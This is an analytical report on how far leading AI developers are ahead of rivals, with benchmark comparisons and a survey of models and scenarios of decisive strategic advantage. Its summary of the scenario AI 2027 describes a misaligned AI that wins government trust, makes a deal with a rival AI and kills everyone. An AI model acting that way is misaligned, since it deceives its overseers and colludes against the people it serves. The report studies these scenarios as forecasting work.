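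A single benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) is a poor measure of the gap between two developers, because the trailing developer's model may be unusually good at that kind of task. A benchmark also stops showing the gap once every model gets nearly full marks. Epoch AI therefore combines more than 50 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scores about 126 on it, GPT-5 scores 150, and the best models of June 2026 scored about 160.

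Gaps also change from day to day. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, it scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had been the first American model to pass that level, on 18 November 2025, so Kimi was five months behind at release. The gap then grew by a day every day until the next good Chinese model came out. Epoch averages over many days because the gap on a single date can be much smaller or larger than usual.

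### The leading companies

GPT-4 held first place on the index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from then until June 2026, which stayed at the top for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

Seven weeks is too short an estimate of a company's lead, because the next top model often comes from the same company. OpenAI's o1 replaced its own o1-mini in first place after 96 days, so OpenAI led continuously for more than six months. It led again from April to November 2025, with four models in succession. But a company can stay in first place for six months while its closest competitor is much less than six months behind. The relevant measure here is how long another company took to reach each score, which we can calculate from the release dates and scores in Epoch's data.

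| Model | Released | First model from another company to pass it | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 352 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 98 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | Grok 4 (xAI) | 84 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 103 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 56 |
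| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | February 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | March 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 96 |

Apart from GPT-4's, these leads range from two weeks to about three and a half months. The exact numbers of days are uncertain because the margins of error are several points wide, and Grok 4 passed o3 by less than a fifth of a point. Epoch notes that several models would have led for moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. The gap between the leading companies has clearly narrowed since GPT-4, but the later leads show no steady trend.

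Some of the narrowing may come from faster progress rather than closer competition. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. At the slower rate, a company seven points behind needs 14 months to reach the leader's present level. At the faster rate it needs six, so the lag in months can shrink even if the gap in points stays the same.

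### First place in October and November 2026

More recent rankings come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models and publishes a combined index. When it launched the fifth version of the index on 27 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was first with 58 points, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was second with 57, and Google's best model, Gemini 4 Argon, had 50 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The next day, Google took first place with 59 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026).

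About a week later the order was the same. *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* (Souissi, 2026) gives Gemini 4 Carbon 60 points and Claude Opus 5.5 59 for the first week of November. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that by 17 November Anthropic was back in first place with Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra was second with 62 points, ahead of Google. The lead had changed companies at least twice in three weeks, and OpenAI had been close throughout without taking it.

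Google's researchers must have spent some time developing Carbon, with its nine-point gain, while the public ranking put Google eight points behind. Even after launching Carbon, Google offered it only to selected users.

Which company leads also depends on the ranking. In the week of 16 to 22 November, Google held the top three places on Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous answers. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on the votes, gives Gemini 4 Carbon 1,527 points and puts Claude Fable 5.2 seventh with 1,503. On the usual chess-style rating scale, a 24-point difference means voters would choose Carbon over Fable about 53% of the time. A few days later, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, put GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology, although they considered it bad at software engineering.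 Within ten days, three respectable rankings had three different companies in first place.

This makes it hard to tell which of the top three companies leads, let alone measure its lead to the nearest month. If AGI requires a particular skill, such as doing AI research, a company that looks level with its rivals overall could be well ahead or well behind on that skill.

### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run it. The lag between closed and open models is therefore a rough guide to how soon a capability reaches people whom no AI company supervises. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag at three months, or about 7 points on its index. For 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found an average of four months and 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points.

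The four-month figure depends on a generous definition of catching up. Epoch repeatedly resampled the benchmark results and recalculated every model's score. It counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. When it required the open model's main score estimate to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. The frontier usually gains 14 points a year, so 8 points takes about seven months, which also suggests the six-month figure is closer to the time needed to catch up fully.

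The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap is widening. One figure covers five months and the other almost three years, and the earlier figure of 7 points falls just inside the new interval. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis index and finds a lag of 3.4 months in June 2026. It also finds that the lag has ranged from 2.2 to 9.8 months, so a change of about a month is not unusual.

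The gap looks larger on private tests. Developers can train for public benchmarks, intentionally or not, but they can't practise on secret questions. The October index was the first version to draw more than half of its content from private tests or held-out answers, and the best open-weight model's deficit grew from 3 points to 12. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, and harder tests tend to spread models out. But Epoch reports evidence that open models do worse on private benchmarks, so its own estimate of the lag is probably too short.

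Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models in the October ranking, with 46 points. Three weeks later it was 16 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra and further behind Claude Fable 5.2. Open models seem to have fallen further behind that autumn, though the timing of releases may explain part of the change.

### Chinese and American models

Most leading Chinese models have open weights, so the gap between US and Chinese models largely involves the same systems as the gap between closed and open models. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. The study covers models up to December 2025 and treats two models as equal if their scores are within one point. This rule is stricter than the one behind the four-month figure for open models, which probably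 explains much of the difference between the two averages.

Small revisions to the scores can change the measured gap. In the study's data, no Chinese model had caught up with OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. DeepSeek-V3.2 was about two points short. Epoch later recalculated the index with more results, and DeepSeek-V3.2 rose to within one point of o3, close enough to count as equal. Kimi K2.5 was the first Chinese model to score higher than o3, in January 2026, more than nine months after o3's release.

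*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) cites industry analysts who put Chinese models three to six months behind, down from more than a year in 2022. By July 2026, when Moonshot had just announced Kimi K3, some people thought the gap had nearly closed. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index. The model beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot selected.

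In late November, Kimi K3 ranked 22nd on Arena, still the highest of any Chinese model. Its score of 1,488 was 39 points below the leader's, which means voters would prefer the leader about 56% of the time. Ordinary users might barely notice that difference. The 12-point deficit of a Chinese model on the October index is harder to dismiss, because that index tests difficult professional and scientific work.

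The gap between American and Chinese models narrowed a great deal between 2023 and 2025. Kimi K2.6's five-month lag in April 2026 was shorter than the long-run average, and Chinese models looked closer still in July. They looked further behind in the autumn, after American companies had released several stronger models and the main index had moved to private tests. Because these two changes came so close together, it is impossible to tell from the headline scores how much further behind Chinese developers really fell.

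### Europe

Negele and colleagues estimate that European companies' models are 6 to 12 months behind the best American and Chinese models. Their paper first appeared in December 2025 and was reissued in May 2026, but it describes 2025 models. The estimate concerns a single model, Magistral Medium from the French company Mistral, which scored 75.3% on MMLU-Pro, against 85.1% for DeepSeek V3.1 and 88% for Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus.

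Data from one model at one time can't show whether the gap is growing. Negele and colleagues expect it to grow, because a company that automates AI research first could improve faster than its rivals. Their figure also depends on which companies they count as European. They exclude Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, because it belongs to an American company. Counting it as European would have put Europe in first place at the start of November.

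A lag of this size can coincide with a much larger commercial gap. By June 2025, OpenAI's annualized revenue was $10 billion, while Mistral expected $60 million for the whole year. The lag in quality probably isn't the only cause of that gap, because OpenAI had other advantages, including an earlier start.

### How long rivals took to match a new method

The average gaps mostly reflect steady improvement through widely known approaches. A project that reached AGI through a new idea might get a longer lead, so rivals' response to the last major new idea is also relevant.

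OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with open weights, on 20 January 2025. On Epoch's index, R1 scored higher than o1-mini but about three points lower than the full o1, which OpenAI had released in December. An updated R1 came within a point of o1 in May 2025, and a model from Alibaba passed o1 in July. DeepSeek took just over four months to reproduce the method, and Chinese developers took five to seven months to reach the full o1's performance.

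These intervals run from one release to another. OpenAI had the method before September, so DeepSeek's research was more than four months behind, unless DeepSeek had also held R1 back for a similar time.

Press reports of developers catching up much faster call for some caution. Fast Company Middle East describes how the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5 within a week of Anthropic's launch of Claude Opus 4.6, and many people on social media called it a cheap alternative. On Epoch's index, Opus 4.6 scored 155.3 and GLM-5 scored 146.6, slightly below o3, which was already ten months old. GLM-5 may well have been good enough for many customers, but Z.ai had not caught up with Anthropic.

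### What the months mean in capability

METR measures an AI system's time horizon, the length of task that the system completes with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon is now doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the earlier formula for a fixed lead gives the frontrunner's advantage as 2^(*L*/3.6), where *L* is its lead in months. The last column uses the slower trend that METR (2026) reports for 2019 to 2025, a doubling every 196 days.

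| Lead | Where a gap of this size occurs | Ratio at the 2026 rate | Ratio at the older rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | Median stay at the top of Epoch's index | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 3 months | Several of the leading companies' leads | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 4 months | Open models, generous matching | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 6 months | Open models, strict matching | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| 7 months | Chinese models, average since 2023 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
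| 12 months | Upper estimate for Europe | 10 | 3.6 |

The best public models have a time horizon of about 27 hours on METR's newest tasks with checkable answers. On the current trend, a developer three months behind would have a horizon of about 15 hours, and one six months behind about eight and a half. A six-month lead now gives almost the same proportional advantage in time horizon as a one-year lead did at the older rate.

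The rate seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated it after allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the rate changed by less than 10% in every variation. With a 10% error either way, a six-month lead corresponds to a time horizon 2.9 to 3.6 times as long. The horizons are much less certain, since a plausible systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that affected every model equally would not change the ratio between two companies' horizons. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, which remains untested.

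An AI that can complete tasks twice as long might make no difference to a company's position, or it might be just capable enough to run a research project without help. The conversion also assumes that the follower's progress follows the same curve as the leader's, which is doubtful for companies that train their models differently.

### What outsiders can't see

All these measurements compare models that testers can use, so they can misstate the gap between two companies if one waits longer than the other before releasing. For example, a leader might finish a model on 1 January and release it on 1 July, while a follower finishes an equally good one on 1 September and releases it on 1 October. The releases are three months apart, but the models were finished eight months apart.

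Companies wait different lengths of time before releasing their models. OpenAI held GPT-4 for about seven months before releasing it, and in September 2026 it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. A developer with few customers and a reputation to build has more reason to publish quickly. The published gaps therefore probably understate the lead of the most advanced laboratories over open-weight developers. For the leading American companies, the published gaps could be either too large or too small.

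Even evaluators with unusual access can reveal only part of what they learn. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined confidential information about Anthropic's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic is right, it has useful knowledge that its rivals don't yet have. Tests of released models can't measure how many months of lead that knowledge gives Anthropic.

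Training for the tests creates the opposite problem, because it makes followers look better than they are. *How to game the METR plot* points out that an older set of METR's tasks had only 14 in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, and many of those involved cybersecurity or training AI models. A company that trained its model on similar exercises could get one or two more tasks right and raise the model's measured horizon considerably. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) gave private tests more weight in its index to prevent gaming.

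Distillation can also inflate a follower's scores, and a follower that relies on it would fall further behind if the leader stopped selling access to its models. Today's gaps are measured in a market where anyone can usually pay to use the leader's best or second-best model.

### From today's gaps to the gap at AGI

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's conclusion that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. Whether this shortens the lag in months depends on whether rivals share the faster progress or each company's speedup comes from its own AI.

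The lag of open-weight models did not shrink in early 2026, which is slight evidence for the second possibility. But five months of data is too little to settle the question, and the acceleration may have affected some developers much more than others. A company that could use its best system for research before selling it would have an advantage that earlier leaders did not have.

Of the 18 models that have led Epoch's index, only GPT-4 stayed in front for almost a year. If AGI comes from a similarly large step, the developer that takes it could have a lead several times longer than usual, but a rival could follow within weeks if AGI comes from many small improvements.

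### Comparison with the early estimates

Bostrom expected a lag of a few months to a few years, and Yudkowsky's examples mostly ran from three months to three years. The gaps between the leading companies are at the bottom of those ranges or below them. Open-weight, Chinese and European developers are typically four months to a year behind, which is within both ranges but far below their upper ends. The longest gap in these data was the 14 months between GPT-4 and the first Chinese model to pass it.

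Short gaps are a problem for MIRI's original plan, which needed at least a year for safety work. A company with a lead as long as GPT-4's would not have finished that work before its nearest rival caught up, and one with a three-month lead would have finished at most a quarter of it. The nearest careless rival might be further behind, but the tests don't measure how careful a company is.

Yudkowsky's prediction of five followers within two years holds up better. GPT-4 was not dangerous in his sense, but at least five other companies passed its score on Epoch's index within two years: Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI. The first took almost a year, and the other four followed within the next 12 months.

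## Models and scenarios of when a lead becomes decisive

Benchmarks can show that one developer is three months ahead of another, but not what the leader could do with that time. Formal models show how that depends on a few assumptions, such as how fast ideas spread. Scenarios work through one set of assumptions in detail, and are better treated as reasoned stories than as evidence.

### How much safety a lead can buy

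*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams can go faster by taking fewer safety precautions. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

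A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team always wins. It chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the leading team's capability is 0.8, the second team's is 0.6 and the enmity is 0.5. The leading team chooses a safety level of 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

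The leader would lose if it chose a safety level above 0.4. If it chose 0.5, for example, the follower could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.3 to the follower, while letting the leader win would be worth only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the follower would cut. When the leader chooses 0.4, the follower gets about 0.2 either way and has no reason to take the extra risk. With a lead of 0.5, the leader could take every precaution.

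A larger *µ* spreads the teams' abilities more widely. It also makes ability more important than risk-taking, since a team never gains more than one point by dropping its precautions. The formulas give these chances of disaster at an enmity of 1:

| Maximum capability (*µ*) | Two teams, nobody knows any capability | Two teams, each knows only its own | Two teams, all capabilities public | Five teams, all capabilities public |
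|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% | 83% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% | 67% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% | 45% |

When teams' abilities vary widely, the best team is usually well ahead of the second and can take more precautions. Adding teams narrows that gap. Surprisingly, the race is safest when nobody knows who is ahead, because a leader cuts its precautions when it can see a rival close behind. Today's developers are closer to the case where teams know each other's capabilities, since anyone can test their released models.

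The lead in this model is an amount of capability, which can be roughly converted to months. One point is the progress a team gains by skipping all its safety work. If that work takes a year, Yudkowsky's minimum, a three-month lead is worth 0.25 points. With that lead, the leader would do a quarter of the safety work at an enmity of 1 and could do all of it at an enmity of 0.25. Improving relations between the teams can therefore help as much as lengthening the lead.

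The model assumes that the first AI ends the race and that all teams agree about the risk. A developer that thinks the danger is imaginary would skip the precautions no matter how far ahead it was.

### When an economic lead feeds itself

A lead might also matter through its effect on the economy. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, written for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) modelled two competing economies. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a head start that keeps growing by itself, so that the follower can't catch up in any period that matters. It doesn't imply that the leader can force the follower to do anything.

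The model tracks the gaps between the two economies in AI quality, extent of AI deployment, and computing hardware. Some versions also include the gap in other capital, such as buildings and machines. Together, these gaps determine the gap in income.

Some gaps shrink as the follower copies the leader, but several feedback loops tend to widen the gap. Better AI is worth deploying more widely, and wider deployment produces experience that improves the AI. Higher income pays for more hardware, which allows still more deployment. The leader's AI may also speed up AI research directly.

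When hardware is plentiful, the technology and deployment gaps widen if the product of the two feedbacks between them is greater than the product of the rates at which each gap would fade by itself. Suppose each gap would fade at a rate of 0.2 a year, halving in about three and a half years, so the product of the rates is 0.04. If better AI increases deployment with a strength of 0.1, and deployment improves AI with the same strength, the product of the feedbacks is 0.01, and the gaps close. If both strengths are 0.3, the product is 0.09, and the gaps widen. If the technology gap grows by itself because AI is speeding up the leader's research, the gaps always widen.

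In Sytsma's model, a lead of any length eventually disappears below the threshold and grows above it. The length of the head start mostly affects how soon the gap becomes extreme. Bostrom, by contrast, compares the length of the lead with the length of takeoff.

A shortage of hardware limits how fast the leader can deploy its AI, but the follower may still not catch up. If the leader spends enough of its extra income on chips and data centres, the shortage mainly holds back the poorer follower.

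Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with widely varying assumptions. The gaps between the leader and the follower closed in about a fifth of them, whether the head start was three months or two years. When investment responded quickly to profits, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 46% of runs with a three-month head start and 62% of runs with a two-year head start.

These head starts are periods during which the leader improves faster for outside reasons, not lead times in the usual sense. At the middle of the range Sytsma used, three months of faster improvement would make the leader's technology only about 13% better than the follower's, and two years would make it 2.7 times as good.

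The percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not forecasts either. In the simulations, the technology gap can change by itself at any rate from shrinking at 0.3 a year to growing at 0.5, so about five-eighths of them include a self-reinforcing technology gap by construction. The two deployment feedbacks each range in strength from 0 to 1, so their product averages 0.25, while the strongest fading the ranges allow gives a product of only 0.11. Each feedback also keeps the same strength for 20 years. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster as the gap grew, the gap would level off, though perhaps at a very large size.

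The simulations are more useful for comparing causes. Of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96% included AI that sped up its own improvement. The other 82 runs reached it without such AI, almost all by reinvesting income in hardware. Sytsma then let the follower restrict the leader's access to chips and slow its research once the leader's income was five times the follower's. A medium-strength response prevented the 100-fold gap in 67% of the runs without self-improving AI, but in only 6% of those with it. Earlier responses generally worked better.

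### Whether AI research speeds itself up

Forethought has studied the strength of that self-improvement in its work on a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software on a fixed stock of chips. The central quantity is *r*, the number of times software doubles in capability when the total research done doubles.

Forethought illustrates this with an AI that writes one research paper a month. After two months and two papers, its software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two copies. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers. Two copies need three months to write them. If the doubling after that takes 18 papers, four copies need four and a half months, so progress is slowing. But suppose the second doubling takes only three papers. Two copies finish in a month and a half, and if the pattern continues, each doubling comes faster than the last.

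In both cases research gets harder, and the pace of progress depends on whether the difficulty grows faster than the number of researchers. If each doubling takes twice as much research as the last, *r* is 1 and progress is exponential. Each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before, so doublings speed up when *r* is above 1 and slow down when it is below 1.

Central estimates of *r* from past progress are 1.4 for image recognition, 0.8 for computer chess and 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing AI needs. Forethought considers the image-recognition estimate, which has a range of 0.8 to 2.4, the most relevant. These figures mostly leave out new capabilities and improvements made after a model's main training. Allowing for both, Forethought guesses that *r* is between 1 and 4.

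That guess comes from a period when researchers had increasing computing power for experiments. With a fixed stock of chips, Forethought lowers it to between 0.5 and 2. That range includes both acceleration and slowdown, so the evidence doesn't settle whether an explosion would happen.

The difference matters a lot to a follower. Suppose the leader's first software doubling after fully automating its research takes one month, and the follower reaches the same point three months later with equal chips and methods.

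| *r* | Each doubling takes | Leader's advantage when the follower starts | Leader's advantage after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer than the last | 5 times | 1.7 times |
| 1 | As long as the last | 8 times | 8 times |
| 3 | 37% less time than the last | Already at the limits of software | None, since both are at the limits |

When *r* is 3, the leader reaches the limits in under three months, before the follower has started. The follower reaches them three months after the leader. The leader therefore has unmatched software for only three months, and its lead is decisive only if it uses that time to gain a lasting advantage. Nobody knows how far those limits are above human-level AI, or whether *r* would stay high until software reached them.

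When *r* is 0.7, the leader's software still improves about thirtyfold in ten months. The leader's advantage is large at first but shrinks quickly, even though the follower stays three months behind.

Forethought thinks long training runs would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, a developer could train a model with ten times as much effective computing power in a third of the time.

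In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) consider AI that improves software, AI that designs better chips, and AI that automates the whole chain of chip production. They expect an intelligence explosion driven by software alone to concentrate power in one company or country, since it needs no new factories, and one that needs the whole chain to spread power across many countries and industries.

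### Turning better software into half the world economy

In a Forethought essay, Davidson argues that to outgrow all the others, a leading country would need to keep its technology secret and produce over half of world output. If it produced less than half, the remaining countries could trade with one another, form the larger economy and grow faster. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, but Davidson estimates that its share would reach about 70% if it gained as much from AI as Britain did from the Industrial Revolution.

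Cutting off trade would be expensive, because no country makes everything it needs. Davidson imagines a break in trade that temporarily cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. If economies were doubling every few weeks, the leader might accept that loss, since it would recover quickly.

Keeping the new technology in the United States could be harder. Most of the world's factories and workers are in other countries, so American AI companies would earn the most by helping foreign factories, such as those in Germany, make new machines. Other companies could then study the machines there.

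A single company would be better at refusing such deals, but it would start with almost no physical capital. Davidson supposes that it acquires $1 trillion of machinery and then has nine months before a rival catches up. Its machinery would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion, to overtake the $400 trillion of productive capital in the rest of the world.

Davidson originally expected physical capital to double about once a year soon after AGI. At that rate, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months and would need a lead of almost nine years to reach $400 trillion. Davidson later added that faster doubling was more plausible if the company had already gone through a software explosion. Even if capital doubled every three months, the company would still need a lead of more than two years.

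In comments on Forethought's essay, Kokotajlo was more optimistic about the leader's chances. He thought even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. He and Davidson disagree mainly about how quickly superintelligent AI could build an industry that reproduces itself.

### How much AI speeds up AI research in 2026

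All of these explosions depend on AI doing most of the research. By 2026, AI was doing a substantial share at the leading laboratories, but its effect on their speed was harder to establish.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) summarizes Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic wrote that AI made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, however, the median estimate was that they individually produced about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model.

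These figures can both be right. If AI made two-thirds of the work four times as fast and left the other third unchanged, the whole project would go only twice as fast. Waiting for experiments to finish could easily account for that other third. People also tend to overestimate how much a new tool helps them, so the poll is weaker evidence than its size suggests.

The remaining human work is shrinking. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which AI must reproduce the results of published papers. AI succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and was close to the maximum score 15 months later. Choosing what to do next is harder to automate. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic compared its model with human researchers at difficult points in real projects. The model matched their judgement on the next step 51% of the time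 in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

Google DeepMind's accounts are harder to reconcile. In October 2026, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that the laboratory had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. In an interview at the end of November, quoted in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. He was using the term broadly, for AI that helps people design, train and debug its successors. AI could help in these ways without yet changing the overall trend. A measured trend is also better evidence of speed than a remark in an interview.

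The view of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is closer to Kavukcuoglu's. cnBeta's *Google被传接近实现“递归自我改进”突破 AI行业减速呼声引发新争议* (2026) reports his view that progress had clearly accelerated since the summer, partly because AI was doing more of the work, and that this was happening across the industry.

Even if only one company worked twice as fast, it would gain just three extra months of progress in three months. That could matter commercially, but it is much smaller than the eightfold advantage in the table above.

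### Two scenarios

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described a much larger acceleration in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought AGI was plausible by 2027 and that automated researchers might then make ten years of algorithmic progress in a year or less. He argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991, when the coalition used better sensors and guided weapons to destroy a large army in a 100-hour ground war.

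If the United States had a comfortable lead, he wanted it to use part of that lead to spend extra time on alignment during the intelligence explosion. If China was only two months behind, the United States would have to race through the most dangerous period. He therefore strongly emphasized preventing theft, which he thought was the easiest way for China to catch up.

If progress runs at ten times the normal speed, a two-year lead yields 20 years of progress, while a two-month lead yields less than two years and might bring no military advantage. The Gulf War is also a favourable example of a technological lead deciding a war, because the coalition had already built its weapons and Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

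*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo and four co-authors, assumes a shorter lead and faster progress. In mid-2026, the fictional American company OpenBrain is about six months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent. China then steals one of OpenBrain's models, and by autumn 2027 DeepCent is only two months behind. By then, OpenBrain's AI makes about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so a two-month lead equals more than eight years of algorithmic progress at the old speed.

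OpenBrain also finds signs that its newest AI is misaligned, and the scenario has two endings. In one, a committee of company leaders and officials decides that a two-month lead is too short to allow for caution. The AI gains the government's trust, makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart and eventually kills everyone. In the other, the committee slows development and takes over the computing power of other American companies, which gives OpenBrain enough of an advantage to build a safer system and stay ahead.

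In both endings, the American AI bargains with the Chinese AI instead of simply defeating China, although it is years ahead by the old measure. The Chinese AI gets a smaller share. The lead determines the terms each side gets and, above all, whether OpenBrain has time to deal with its own AI.

The authors chose 2027 because it was their single most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. Their group has since moved its forecast for automated coding several years later. The early part of the original schedule has held up better. In the scenario, AI makes OpenBrain's research 50% faster in early 2026, which is compatible with what Anthropic reported in August 2026. But the scenario depends on a fiftyfold speed-up by late 2027, and the early match is only weak evidence that this will happen.

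### What could keep a lead from becoming power

Building things takes time even with perfect designs. Suppose the leader needs 18 months to produce enough new weapons to be sure of winning a war. A follower six months behind in AI will have similar designs a year before the leader is ready, and can use that year to build defences. In that case, a six-month lead is useful only if the leader can do something decisive in six months, such as disabling its rival's computers. A follower with more factories could even field the weapons first.

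Nuclear weapons raise the standard for a decisive lead. A country with nuclear-armed submarines at sea can destroy cities even after losing a war, so the leader would have to neutralise almost every warhead at once. Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence might make this possible through sensors that find submarines, swarms of tiny drones that disable launchers, and far better missile defences. The leader would have to build and test all of these, and if it missed even a few warheads, it could lose millions of people.

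Control of space could offer a way around nuclear deterrence. In a 2026 Forethought podcast, two researchers discuss how SpaceX's Starship rocket could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity. The United States might use it to put missile interceptors in orbit and keep rivals out. Rivals could respond by jamming or hacking the satellites, firing lasers from the ground or attacking launch sites. One speaker expects the United States to build such a capability but hold back.

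Other countries and companies could also withhold what the leader needs. ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, could reject poor terms from the leader and wait a few months to deal with the follower. A shorter lead would strengthen ASML's bargaining position. The leader's AI might eventually develop replacements for ASML's machines, but that would use up part of the lead.

The most direct obstacle to turning a lead into a decisive advantage is sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that no great power would let another gain a monopoly on superintelligence. A rival would first spy on the project, then secretly interfere with training runs, then openly attack power supplies or data centres, if necessary with missiles. Since each side knows this, neither should expect a bid for dominance to succeed. They call the result mutual assured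 AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already roughly describes the situation between the superpowers.

A large and obvious lead could be worse than a small one if it gave rivals a reason to attack. The comparison between sabotage and nuclear deterrence is weak in one important respect, because a country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, whereas sabotage works only before the rival has finished its AI. A saboteur therefore has to know how close its rival is to finishing. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show that the AI inside has begun to double its abilities every few weeks.

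The leader can also prepare for attacks by copying its models to several sites, disconnecting them from outside networks and putting them underground. In *AI 2027* the United States launches cyberattacks on DeepCent after the theft, but these do little damage because China has already isolated its main computing centre. Missiles would be harder to stop, but firing them at a nuclear power could start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent, so a government might hesitate until it was too late.

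Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose to reduce these dangers by making the threats explicit, building data centres away from cities and giving rivals more information about each other's projects. Even a moderate chance of losing a $100 billion data centre might persuade a government to negotiate. The threat is more convincing against a project that needs enormous new data centres than against a software explosion on chips that already exist.

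### Where these works agree and disagree

The models and scenarios agree on several conditions:

- A lead is worth most when the leader's own AI speeds up its research and the results don't reach the follower. Copying and theft are the main ways to close it.
- A follower has a better chance of stopping the leader early, before AI has automated research or built a much larger economy.
- Even a dominant project can be unsafe. Armstrong and colleagues, Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* all treat the lead partly as time for safety work, though a leader may choose not to use it that way.

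They disagree on others:

- *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* rely on an intelligence explosion. In Sytsma's model, reinvested income can also make a lead permanent, but it takes longer.
- Aschenbrenner thought a military advantage would take a lead of one to three years. Kokotajlo thinks months might be enough for economic dominance, while Davidson doubts that AI could build factories that quickly.
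- Scarce chips slow a leader down in some of these accounts. In Sytsma's they can also protect it, if it can afford to buy more of them than anyone else.
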